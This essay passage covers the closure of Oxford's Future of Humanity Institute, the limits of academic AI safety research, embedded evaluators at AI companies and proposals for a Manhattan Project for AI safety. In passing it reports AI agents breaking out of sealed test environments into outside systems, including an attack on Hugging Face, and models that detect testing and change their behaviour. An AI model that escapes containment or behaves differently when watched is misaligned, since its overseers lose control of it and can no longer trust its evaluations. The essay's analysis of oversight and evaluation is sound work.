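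Oxford's name mattered most when hardly anyone took AI risk seriously. By the time the Future of Humanity Institute closed, according to the closing statement on its website, AI companies, government agencies, charities and specialised research centres were all pursuing subjects that had once barely survived in a single philosophy department. With so many possible employers, researchers no longer needed Oxford to make them respectable.

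### Why it closed

Sandberg has compared Oxford to a coral reef with many nooks where colourful fish can hide, and he thinks his institute outgrew its nook. Just before the pandemic it had around 40 staff, as well as interns and visitors. It was larger than the philosophy faculty that housed it, and most of its staff were not philosophers.

The faculty and the institute also judged work differently. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of the institute, told Ough that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while the institute valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". According to Bostrom, the faculty might hire someone to teach ancient philosophy and replace them 40 years later with another specialist in the same field. The institute wanted to change subjects and recruit quickly. But the faculty had reason to be cautious, because it was answerable for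 the institute's staff and accounts, and a department built around permanent posts will struggle to supervise dozens of people on short contracts.

The institute's staff blame bureaucracy. One administrator invented a unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails. Getting one small grant into the institute's account took that much work after the funder and the university had both approved it.

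University administration caused a more serious problem during the pandemic. Jan Kulveit led a project that forecast the first wave of Covid-19. He wanted to extend it to the whole world and warn of a possible second wave, and a philanthropic funder offered the money. Oxford does not seem to have refused it formally, but accepting it proved too difficult, partly because the grant would have paid for outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened. Kulveit came to worry that universities would be too slow for some of the other risks the institute studied. For research on a fast-moving technology, this counts against academic institutes more than the 308 emails do, since a patient administrator could get through those.

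Several staff told Ough that relations worsened after the philosopher Chris Timpson became chair of the faculty in 2018. Timpson declined to comment. In 2020 the faculty froze fundraising and hiring. It sometimes negotiated exceptions, but by June 2022 the institute's staff had shrunk to its 2017 level. Open Philanthropy tried to help by asking the vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy, which apparently annoyed the university.

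The institute contributed to its own troubles. Sandberg admits that it put too little effort into university politics and social relations, repeatedly misjudged how other parts of Oxford would receive its messages, and kept the informal habits of a small group for too long as it grew. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior member of staff, wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". The offences Ough heard about were small. Staff used the wrong email program and travelled without risk assessments. According to Asterisk, the faculty also once had to pay the monthly charges on a visitor's SIM card that nobody had cancelled.

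Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the programme for junior scholars, resigned in August 2021. In his resignation letter, he praised Bostrom as a thinker but called him a bad delegator who put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Someone else passed the letter to the faculty. Bostrom regarded it as well-meant but said it set the institute back administratively by about a year. Cremer told Ough that Bostrom's stubbornness was a virtue in a philosopher but a poor quality in the head of an institute that had to survive politically.

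Two scandals followed. In late 2022 the businesses of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried collapsed in fraud. He had been planning large gifts to causes like the institute's, and some of its staff had travelled to the Bahamas to meet his circle. In January 2023 Bostrom published and apologised for a 1996 email in which he had written that black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. The university suspended him during an investigation, then told him in August that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere.

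These scandals probably did not start the process, because the freeze came first. In *FHI has shut down yesterday*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, someone Oxford had consulted about the institute's future says that relations were "already highly dysfunctional" before the controversy over the email. Another participant sympathises with Oxford because, in their view, the institute had blurred the line between research and activism. Participants in *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, a similar discussion on LessWrong, disagree about whether the university objected to the hiring of many junior people, and all these accounts are hearsay to some degree.

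In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Bostrom says the university told him that it lacked the capacity to manage the institute, and that the email had nothing to do with the decision. Oxford has not contradicted him, and has said publicly only that it regularly considers the best structures for research and that others at Oxford would probably continue the work. Cherwell, the Oxford student newspaper, reported that Bostrom spoke of "pressure to conform".

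The institute had few defenders among other philosophers. David Wallace, commenting on *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute*, a report on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, noted that the site's readers usually sympathise when a philosophy centre closes, and regretted that some of them were gloating this time.

Nobody outside the university can say how much each cause mattered. Both the staff's complaints and Sandberg's admissions fit a simple account in which an institute of four people could work under Oxford's rules but one of 40 could not, unless either the institute or the university changed. Neither changed enough, although the staff discussed appointing a chief executive, moving to a college or the physics faculty, or leaving Oxford altogether. They were reluctant to give up the university's name. Bostrom told Asterisk that he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020.

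### Other centres

Dafoe's governance team left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions, and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. In 2024 Sandberg described it as one of the leading institutions in its field. The team had begun with the university's name, students and colleagues, and left when it needed to hire. Starting a team this way and moving it out when it needs to hire may be the best use of a university for such work, though Dafoe's team also left with a reputation that a new organisation would lack.

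Ó hÉigeartaigh, then the Oxford institute's administrator, helped create Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and became its first executive director. Sandberg calls the two institutes siblings that took different approaches to similar questions. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Stuart Russell founded at Berkeley in 2016, belongs to computer science. It should avoid one of the Oxford institute's difficulties, because a computer science department expects to hire people who write software.

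A closer comparison is the Global Priorities Institute, which Oxford opened in 2018 to study how to do the most good. It dealt with the same philosophy faculty and shared many of the Future of Humanity Institute's interests, but its work looked more like ordinary academic research, and its researchers published widely in peer-reviewed journals. It also closed, at the end of July 2025. Its farewell page gives no reason, and it may simply have run out of money or leaders. When Ough published his chapter in 2025, he could still point to its survival as a contrast, which made it easier to blame the older institute's closure on how it conducted itself. Now that both have closed, the comparison can't be used as proof that a more conventional institute would have been safe.

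Within four months of closing Bostrom's institute, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same faculty, with new staff and more attention to classical philosophy. So the university was still willing to house research on large questions about AI, at least when different people did it.

### How far one institute can be a guide

The Oxford institute had one director throughout and, for most of its last decade, relied heavily on one circle of donors. We can't tell which of its features mattered, because we don't know how it would have done with a better manager or a friendlier faculty. It is also famous because it did well. Groups that were funded for a few years to think about the future and produced nothing of note are rarely the subject of an oral history, so we can't infer much from this institute's success about how often such groups succeed.

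One former member told Sandberg that the institute depended on rare people and a particular intellectual culture, and that a manager who copied its structure would be acting like a cargo cult. If that is true, a funder who paid for ten copies should expect much less than ten times the result, and a government that hired 1,000 researchers at once would have even more trouble finding such people.

Sandberg nevertheless wants more places like the institute. He told Ough that some clusters of people doing intense creative work had mattered a great deal in the past, though he did not claim that his own institute had reached their level. His examples included the cafés of 1920s Vienna, Xerox's research laboratory in California, and the Manhattan Project's laboratory at Los Alamos, none of which was a university department.

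## Can universities still do this research?

When Oxford opened the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005, there were no dangerous AI systems to experiment on, and a researcher needed little more than a salary and time to think. Much safety research now consists of experiments on existing models, and companies build the most capable ones. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that industry produced nearly 90 per cent of notable AI models in 2024, and that the research organisation Epoch AI found none from a university. But academics still write a large share of the papers about these models.

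### Who publishes safety research

The number of AI safety papers accepted at machine learning and ethics conferences rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of all accepted papers, according to *Whose Safety?* (2026). Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports a claim from the film *The AI Doc* that fewer than 200 people focus specifically on AI safety, while more than 20,000 work on AGI. So few people are unlikely to have written 1,282 papers in a year, so the film must define safety much more narrowly.

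In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) counted papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. They used an OpenAI model to help identify the papers, and found 795 from the universities and 383 from the companies. Academics' true lead in papers is probably larger, since six universities are only a small part of academia.

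Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for their safety research than any of the six universities. Citations partly measure fame, and many people will cite a company's paper because they use its model. But Strauss and colleagues also found that the companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing, while only academics still paid attention to ethics and bias. Alignment is closer to existential risk, so universities probably do a smaller share of the work that matters here than of safety research as a whole.

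The count leaves out non-profits, which is a serious omission, because they have done some of the most important testing of unreleased models.

### Chips

Researchers train and run AI models on graphics processing units, or GPUs. Allen and Taufer report that a typical academic in a 2024 survey could use about four at a time, and that 85 per cent of respondents had no budget for renting more over the internet.

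The gap between the most powerful company and public machines is wider, and it is growing. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the performance of the leading company machines grew 2.7-fold a year between 2019 and March 2025, while that of the leading government and academic machines grew 1.9-fold. At those rates the companies' advantage doubles about every two years. By March 2025 the largest known public machine, El Capitan at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, had 22 per cent of the performance of Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI.

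Most academic projects do not need a computer on the scale of Colossus. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 6,517 papers from 2022 to 2024 on foundation models, the large models that people adapt to many tasks. Of these papers, 4,851 had senior authors at universities and 1,425 had senior authors in industry. The median accepted paper used four GPUs. Only studies of pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, reported using significantly more.

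These numbers are rough, because only about a sixth of the papers stated how many GPUs they used. Hao and colleagues also surveyed 229 first authors. Among those whose answers they could compare with a published figure, 46 per cent had used more GPUs than they reported, often because they had left some experiments out of the paper.

Extra chips do not reliably make research more influential either. In Hao's data, citations correlated only modestly with the number of GPUs, though more strongly with total computing performance. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) draws the same conclusion from papers on language technology. Researchers in that field are still using more chips. The share of papers reporting only one or two GPUs fell from 49.5 per cent in 2020 to 35.9 per cent in 2025, and papers with industry authors tended to use the most.

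All of this evidence comes from finished projects. Academics with four GPUs will choose questions they can answer with four GPUs, and nobody counts the experiments they never tried. So the median shows that a university can produce a lot of research with little compute, but not that this research includes the most important safety work.

### Staff and time

Universities also compete for people against employers with far more money. An American computing department that awards doctorates and ranks at the 90th percentile for research spending spent $45.5 million on research in the latest year that Allen and Taufer cite. Safe Superintelligence, a private laboratory that former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever founded in June 2024, raised $1 billion in its first four months (Singh, 2026, *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*). That would pay for about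 22 years of research at such a department.

Researchers who leave a university for a company, as Jan Leike did after Oxford, remain in the field, and the field may benefit from the move. But those who join an AI developer are no longer independent of it.

Researchers who stay at universities have less time for research than their job titles suggest. Allen and Taufer describe academics who must also act as budget planners, project managers and compliance officers. Grants have also become harder to win. The US National Science Foundation funded 26 per cent of proposals in one year and 19 per cent in the next, so an average applicant now needs about five attempts per grant instead of four.

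AI develops quickly compared with academic projects. The median project in Hao's survey took 123 days. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* An academic who began a project of that median length on 1 July, using the best model then available, would have finished around 1 November with results about a model three generations behind the company's own. Posting the paper online avoids the wait for peer review but doesn't shorten the project.

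This is less of a problem for some questions than for others. A proof stays valid when a company trains a new model, and a method for detecting deception may still work on it, but a measurement of what the best AI can do goes out of date almost immediately.

### What each kind of work requires

Philosophy, theory, forecasting and policy still suit a university, because they need little compute and no permission. *Whose Safety?* is an example of cheap research on an awkward subject. It tests whether research on racial harm spread to mainstream conferences as safety research did, and specifies a result that would contradict its hypothesis. At the four machine learning conferences that publish most safety research, only 30 of 3,307 papers on safety or ethics focused on race. A study like this requires a collection of papers and a careful way to classify them, and an AI company has little reason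 to commission it.

Forecasters depend more on AI companies than they used to. In November 2026 METR, a Californian non-profit that tests frontier models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Much of the acceleration came from unreleased models. A university forecaster who had read every published paper and tested every public model could still have missed much of the evidence.

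Researchers can experiment on open-weight models without anyone's permission, though they need some compute. The developer of such a model publishes its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, so researchers can download, inspect and retrain it. Hao and colleagues found that academics and others used Meta's open-weight Llama models more than any other kind. About 36 per cent of the papers they examined dealt with adapting a model after its initial training, and another 49 per cent with running one. Both can be done on a few GPUs.

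The most useful experimental work that universities can do on alignment is probably testing safety methods on models they can modify. For instance, they can deliberately train a bad habit into a model and see whether a proposed method finds and removes it. It is hard to know whether the result also holds for a stronger model that its developer keeps secret.

Outsiders can usually send text to a closed model and read the reply but cannot inspect its workings. Strauss and colleagues say that only the companies hold the records of how people use their models, the reports of safety failures and the data used to adjust the models' behaviour. Academic partnerships with companies usually give researchers limited access and require the company's approval before publication.

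Researchers with complete access to a finished model would still miss some of the danger. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Companies use new models internally long before they release them, and the risk also depends on how well they monitor those models. A model may also detect that it is being tested and change its behaviour. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do the kind of evaluation it recommends, but the Hugging Face case supports the conclusion, since the agents involved were still inside OpenAI.

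### How outsiders get access

For years, developers have let some outsiders test their models, usually by agreement and shortly before release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had given outside assessors early versions of its o3 model, and named the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs among those it worked with. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI went further for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each giving METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the text in which a model works through a problem before answering). The companies then decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose.

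In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company with access similar to that of employees. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same, and both companies signed a voluntary White House accord on outside assessment. By December Anthropic had partly kept its promise, and OpenAI had made considerably less progress.

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide notes that Anthropic pays for this work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture is a poor example of an independent auditor because it has so much to lose from a bad report.

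Anthropic's arrangement with METR is much better. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started to give a METR team employee-like access. Six people received company laptops, office space and internal tools. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR may publish without Anthropic's approval, although the company can remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data and some details of its model design. METR can also say what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it agrees with the removal. No other evaluator had that level of access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* explains that SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

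OpenAI announced its own pilot on 16 November, with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists rules on matters from employee interviews to publication. The four agreements differ a good deal:

- Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
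- METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions.
- Transluce, a non-profit, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's own tests of alignment.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and correct training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

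None of this seems to amount to what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part, can request redactions, and does not allow them to publish results about models that it uses only internally, which a university would have no other way to learn about. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, can say publicly which requests for access the company refused, and will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

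Other outsiders objected to how little the assessors could learn from staff. According to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance, and no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. The fairest view seems to be that of Mowshowitz (2026), who in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* is glad that OpenAI chose credible partners without being forced to, but thinks the pilot doesn't keep Altman's promise.

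The promise had already caused trouble inside OpenAI. In October the company dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC report reprinted by Formosa Deportiva. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two also said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outsiders, which would make an evaluator's interviews less useful.

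None of these evaluators is a university. Academics could do the work in principle, but the terms would be awkward for them. Doctoral students need to publish, and few supervisors would advise them to spend months on a thesis that a company can redact. Lecturers with classes to teach can't easily move into OpenAI's offices for four months.

### Who checks the companies?

Events in 2026 made the old argument for independent research more urgent. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had escaped from supposedly sealed tests and entered outside organisations' systems. The public has learned about such incidents mainly from the companies, which had good reason to describe them favourably. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control",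 as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. No court has tested that number yet, and a company's own announcements are not a reliable way to check it.

Independent reviewers sometimes contradict a developer. In a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its model, which METR considered weak evidence because of the sample size and the wording of the questions. METR was less critical of the August report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

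The usual reply is that outsiders lack the means to check. After the Hugging Face attack, two people from METR and one from another non-profit had six days at OpenAI's offices, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, although they wrote in their report that the agents had much worse judgment than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

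METR's study of Anthropic's progress had more time but few people. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's best guess was that the pace of progress had doubled, but it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

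Other researchers cannot fully check that estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic did this under an older agreement that let it remove any non-public information, so the redactions don't test the terms announced in October. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that they made the work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them partly on the ground that the details would show other developers how to go faster. Bostrom's warning about publishing ways to make AI more powerful supports this argument, though the argument also suits a company that wants to keep its commercial secrets.

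Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the inspectors whom regulators station in large banks. Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, thinks the comparison works against the company. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, whereas a big bank has rotating teams of examiners who follow procedures developed over decades. Bank examiners also have legal authority, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

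The reply is right about the present evaluators, but that is a reason to give outsiders more staff and firmer rights, not to rely on the companies. Money is part of the problem. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no fees from developers, although they have given it access to their models and free use of them. Relying on donations protects METR's independence but limits how many people it can hire.

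Universities have long had the staff and legal standing to be independent, but they are not completely free of the AI industry. Hao and colleagues could identify the type of funder for roughly 1,000 foundation model papers, and 29 per cent of those had corporate funding. A professor with a permanent post can still criticise a developer without fear of losing her salary, though the developer may cut off her access.

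### Private laboratories

Some researchers have left the large developers to start their own laboratories, which compete with universities and companies for the same small group of people. Singh reports that The Economist counted 29 of these "neolabs" founded over two years, with a combined $23 billion in funding. Fewer than 35 per cent had a commercial product, which suggests that many now offer the kind of long-term research, with no product to sell, that universities used to offer.

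Only some neolabs are devoted to safety. Safe Superintelligence, which says its only goal and product is a safe superintelligence, has raised a reported $8 billion. That is at least four times what Los Alamos cost, which Alex Wellerstein's figures put at between $1.2 billion and $2 billion in present-day money. But the company intends to build superintelligence as well as make it safe, so it resembles a privately funded development programme more than a safety institute. Unless it lets outsiders examine its work, it will also be the only judge of whether it has succeeded.

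Conjecture, an alignment start-up, has investigated systems with deliberately limited abilities that reason in ways people can follow. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, a non-profit, is looking for safety mechanisms whose guarantees people can analyse before anyone uses the system. Researchers could also do this kind of work at a university, where they would have fewer chips but no investors to satisfy.

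Investors can also change a laboratory's purpose or sell it. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned down its approach. If Goodfire had accepted, OpenAI would have owned one of the outsiders it had invited to study its models.

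## What would a Manhattan Project for AI safety do, and why do people want one?

A government laboratory with its own frontier models would not need a company's permission to study them, and no company could buy it. Sam Harris called for a Manhattan Project on AI in 2016 but did not say how it would work. Others began to propose details in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

### Samuel Hammond's plan

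Samuel Hammond published one of the fullest plans in May 2023, first in Politico and then at greater length in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). He thought the usual consultations between agencies would take too long. Forecasters on the website Metaculus then expected "weak" AGI, a system that could compete with a typical college-educated person on most tasks, in 2026. (By July 2026 they expected it in August 2028.)

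His project would have five functions:

- It would bring together the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to disclose their plans in confidence, agree on safety rules and hold off an arms race.
- It would build government data centres with an air gap, meaning no connection to outside networks, so that a powerful model could not escape onto the internet.
- It would compel the companies to collaborate on alignment, and to train and test dangerous models in secure facilities.
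- It would let academics and other outside scientists study the inner workings of large models such as GPT-4.
- It would run a computing service on which the government could train its own models, both to protect sensitive data and to limit the power of companies.

Officials at the Department of Energy or another civilian agency would be in charge. Hammond suggested three levels of control, like those for biology laboratories. Companies could keep making products based on existing models without restriction. A company building a model slightly more powerful than GPT-4 would have to disclose its plans, accept tests and outside audits, and keep the model's weights closed. The riskiest work, including the largest training runs, could take place only in government data centres. Officials could use a training run's compute as a rough guide to its danger, and lower the compute limit if someone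 discovered a more efficient way to train.

Hammond presents all this as an alternative to heavy regulation, which he expects established industries to hijack. But a rule about where a company may train its models is itself strict regulation.

Hammond also wanted the government to train models far more powerful than companies could profitably build, including some that might be dangerous. Researchers would then see what such models could do years before companies sold them. They could also deliberately train models to misbehave, which he thought too risky for a private company. He admitted the project might create a superintelligence by accident, but he would rather find out under controlled conditions. If alignment is as hard as Eliezer Yudkowsky's followers believe, he argued, either everyone is dead anyway or the project will produce solid evidence for shutting it down.

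The argument that we would be "dead anyway" leaves out timing. A project that brought the disaster forward by five years would remove five years in which someone might solve the problem or persuade governments to stop.

Hammond compared the cost of the Manhattan Project, which he put at $24 billion in today's money, with an upper estimate of $200 million for training GPT-4. On those figures, the project cost as much as training 120 such models. He called $24 billion pocket change for the US government, and thought several billion would be enough to give an early view of what was coming. Most of the wartime money went on factories rather than research, but Hammond's project would also spend heavily on buildings and equipment, which makes the comparison fairer in his case.

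The comparison is also outdated because private spending has grown. US private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, according to CSIS's *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, so Hammond's $24 billion is less than a quarter of one year's private spending. That budget would have put the government well ahead of the market in 2023, but it might not be enough to keep up now.

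### International designs

In the same month, a sociologist at the University of Chicago proposed an international "San Francisco Project" in an essay for Salon. Governments would fund it on a more ambitious scale than the Manhattan Project to solve the technical problem of building safe AI. The sociologist found the case for pausing AI development compelling but thought a pause was politically impossible because too much profit was at stake. The remaining option was to speed up safety research. The project would have to work only on safety and alignment, because otherwise it might make AI more powerful.

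A Manhattan Project for AI safety could take any of three forms: a single air-gapped site for researchers and computers, large grants to safety laboratories at several universities, or cash prizes, including perhaps $1 billion for a complete solution to alignment. The grants would expand the academic approach rather than replace it. The billion-dollar prize would need judges who could recognise a complete solution, but researchers have not agreed on what one would look like.

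*An International Manhattan Project for Artificial Intelligence*, an essay from the same period, says more about who would control the project. The United States, China, Europe, Britain, Japan and India would pay for it but would not govern it or appoint its governing body. That body would consist of respected scientists, including one from each participating country. Companies would contribute staff and computers and accept limits on some kinds of research. In return, participants could use the project's discoveries at once. Military-grade security would keep those discoveries from everyone else unless the project published them. The essay calls itself naive and full of holes. One hole is that a government would have to pay billions for research that it doesn't control and that its rivals could use immediately.

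Others prefer to compare such a project with CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which several countries fund because no university could afford its machines. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a "CERN for AI" could mean a body that supplies computing power to any large AI project, one that builds AI for purposes such as clean energy and medicine, or one that concentrates on understanding and controlling AI systems. An international body would have a better claim to legitimacy than one country or company, especially if it had democratically accountable members from every region.

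Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, describe a version devoted to safety. Their AI Safety Project would give leading researchers and engineers compute and access to advanced models, possibly alongside similar work at companies. Their main doubts were that companies might not provide enough access to their models, and that taking safety researchers away from the laboratories that build them might be a mistake. They were more confident that international bodies should set standards and help countries follow them. Several of them worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, so they knew the problem of access from the companies' side.

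### Proposals since 2024

Judd Rosenblatt, chief executive of AE Studio, called for a Manhattan Project for alignment in the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *How Trump can make AI safe*, around the time Donald Trump returned to office. He wanted the government to fund many neglected and unconventional ideas at once. He also wanted it to prioritise making AI more capable, since he believes the best alignment research also makes AI more capable. This priority makes his plan easier to sell to a president who wants to beat China, but it removes the Salon essay's main safeguard.

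The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a permanent American centre that would fund and direct research on alignment, control and security, and warn the government of threats. The paper compares the effect a catastrophic AI incident could have on the AI industry to the effect of the Three Mile Island accident on nuclear power.

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Aaron Dorshow, a policy analyst, asked Congress for research programmes and "moonshots" in what he calls assurance science, the study of how to find and manage the risks of AI systems. His article *Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack*, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, supports the Reliable AI Research Act as a first step. He uses the Human Genome Project as his precedent rather than the Manhattan Project, and he doesn't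 ask for a central laboratory or a specific amount of funding.

The Washington Examiner's *An AI agent just broke containment. Congress needs a $3 billion response* asks for $1.2 billion for the Genesis Mission in the 2027 financial year and at least $3 billion a year after that. It was written by the president of the University of Arizona, who chairs a Department of Energy subcommittee on Genesis. Genesis is a federal effort to use AI in science, so the request suggests that fear of an escaped agent can help to raise money for AI work that has little to do with preventing escapes. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) had already announced large commitments to the programme.

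### How the designs differ

Miles Brundage, who has proposed his own "CERN for AI", concedes in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that both this name and "Manhattan Project for AI" could refer to very different things. Chessen and Martell (2025), for instance, prefer the Apollo programme as a model, but for a project to build AGI. Brundage says that much depends on choices such as who makes the decisions and whether the project replaces private AI development or works alongside it. The safety proposals leave many of these choices open:

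| Proposal | Scope | Who directs it | Secrecy | Power over companies | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammond | National | Energy Department or another civilian agency | Riskiest work secret, some models open to outside scientists | Yes | Several billion dollars |
| Salon | International | Not stated | Depends on the form | None | No total; perhaps a $1 billion prize |
| *An International Manhattan Project for Artificial Intelligence* | International | Scientists | Secret at first | Only over companies that join | Billions from major powers |
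| Ho and colleagues | International | Not settled | Not settled | Access to models in doubt | Not stated |
| Rosenblatt | National | Not stated | Not stated | None stated | "Massively increased", no figure |
| Dorshow | National | Programmes set up by Congress | Not stated | None stated | Not stated |

Hammond is the only one who would force every large American developer to take part. Most of the others propose spending public money on research and leaving the companies free to do as they like. If such a programme produced a good safety method, a developer could still ignore it.

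### Would companies pay for the research anyway?

The main economic argument for public money is that safety knowledge is a public good. If a company publishes a way to make models honest, its competitors can use it too, so the company bears the whole cost and gets only part of the benefit. Dorshow thinks companies have even less reason to invest because they compete with each other and can't know whether years of difficult research will produce anything. He adds that philanthropy is too limited to fill the gap.

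People who make this argument sometimes support it by comparing public and private spending on AI. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, quotes an estimate that private companies invest roughly $23,000 in AI for every dollar allocated to the National AI Research Resource, a federal scheme that gives researchers computing power. This shows that the scheme is tiny, but it doesn't measure spending on safety.

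Companies also have commercial reasons to fund some safety work, since few customers want an AI agent that causes harm. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already produce much of the most-cited safety research, and investors have put billions into Safe Superintelligence. The public-good argument is therefore strongest for work that would help every developer without giving any of them an advantage, such as tests that regulators could use, and for work on problems that would arise only with systems nobody sells yet.

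Public money might also lead companies to do less. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) raises this worry about an international safety project, and warns that shared research might spread technology with harmful uses. Dorshow answers that research funding from the National Institutes of Health led to more biotechnology patents without driving out private investment. But patents cover discoveries that a company can own and sell. It is less clear that firms would respond the same way to public research on problems they have little reason to work on.

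### Experiments that make no money

Some safety experiments would be useful even though they produced a worse model. Hammond gives an example from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. OpenAI had used GPT-4 to write explanations of the 307,200 neurons in the much older GPT-2. Only about 1,000 explanations (0.3 per cent) accounted for at least 80 per cent of what the neuron did, and most of those neurons were not very interesting. One reason so few did is that an efficient model uses each neuron for several concepts. A developer could train a large model with a separate neuron for each concept, but it would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a product that performed worse than its competitors'.

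Building a transparent model is probably the best argument for a programme much larger than a university can run. The work is too expensive for ordinary research grants and too unprofitable for companies. The government also wouldn't need to be ahead of the market, because the model would be worth studying even if it were two years behind the best commercial one.

Hammond's plan to train dangerous models early is harder to defend, since it works only if the state can outspend the companies. Researchers can already do some of this work on small open-weight models at much lower cost. But the attack on Hugging Face strengthens his case for an air gap, since OpenAI's agents got out of its sealed environment.

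### Would researchers do better together?

The Salon essay proposes bringing the "brightest minds" of a generation to the problem, much as Los Alamos brought together physicists. But moving good researchers between institutions doesn't increase their number. The field gains only if they become more productive after the move, or if the programme trains people who would otherwise have done something else.

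Taking safety staff away from frontier laboratories may make AI less safe, which is why Ho and colleagues worried about it. Someone inside a company can see the next model early and object to the way it is trained. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* suggests giving company researchers joint appointments or advisory positions instead. This would keep them close to the models, though they would still have a financial interest in their employer.

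Researchers at a single site could also more easily end up sharing the same assumptions. When OpenAI gave money to a British grant scheme for alignment research, its vice-president of research, Mia Glaese, said that the field needed "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches", according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*. OpenAI may find independent teams easier to deal with than a government laboratory with legal powers, but her point agrees with what Nick Bostrom told funders in 2015.

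### Access and secrets

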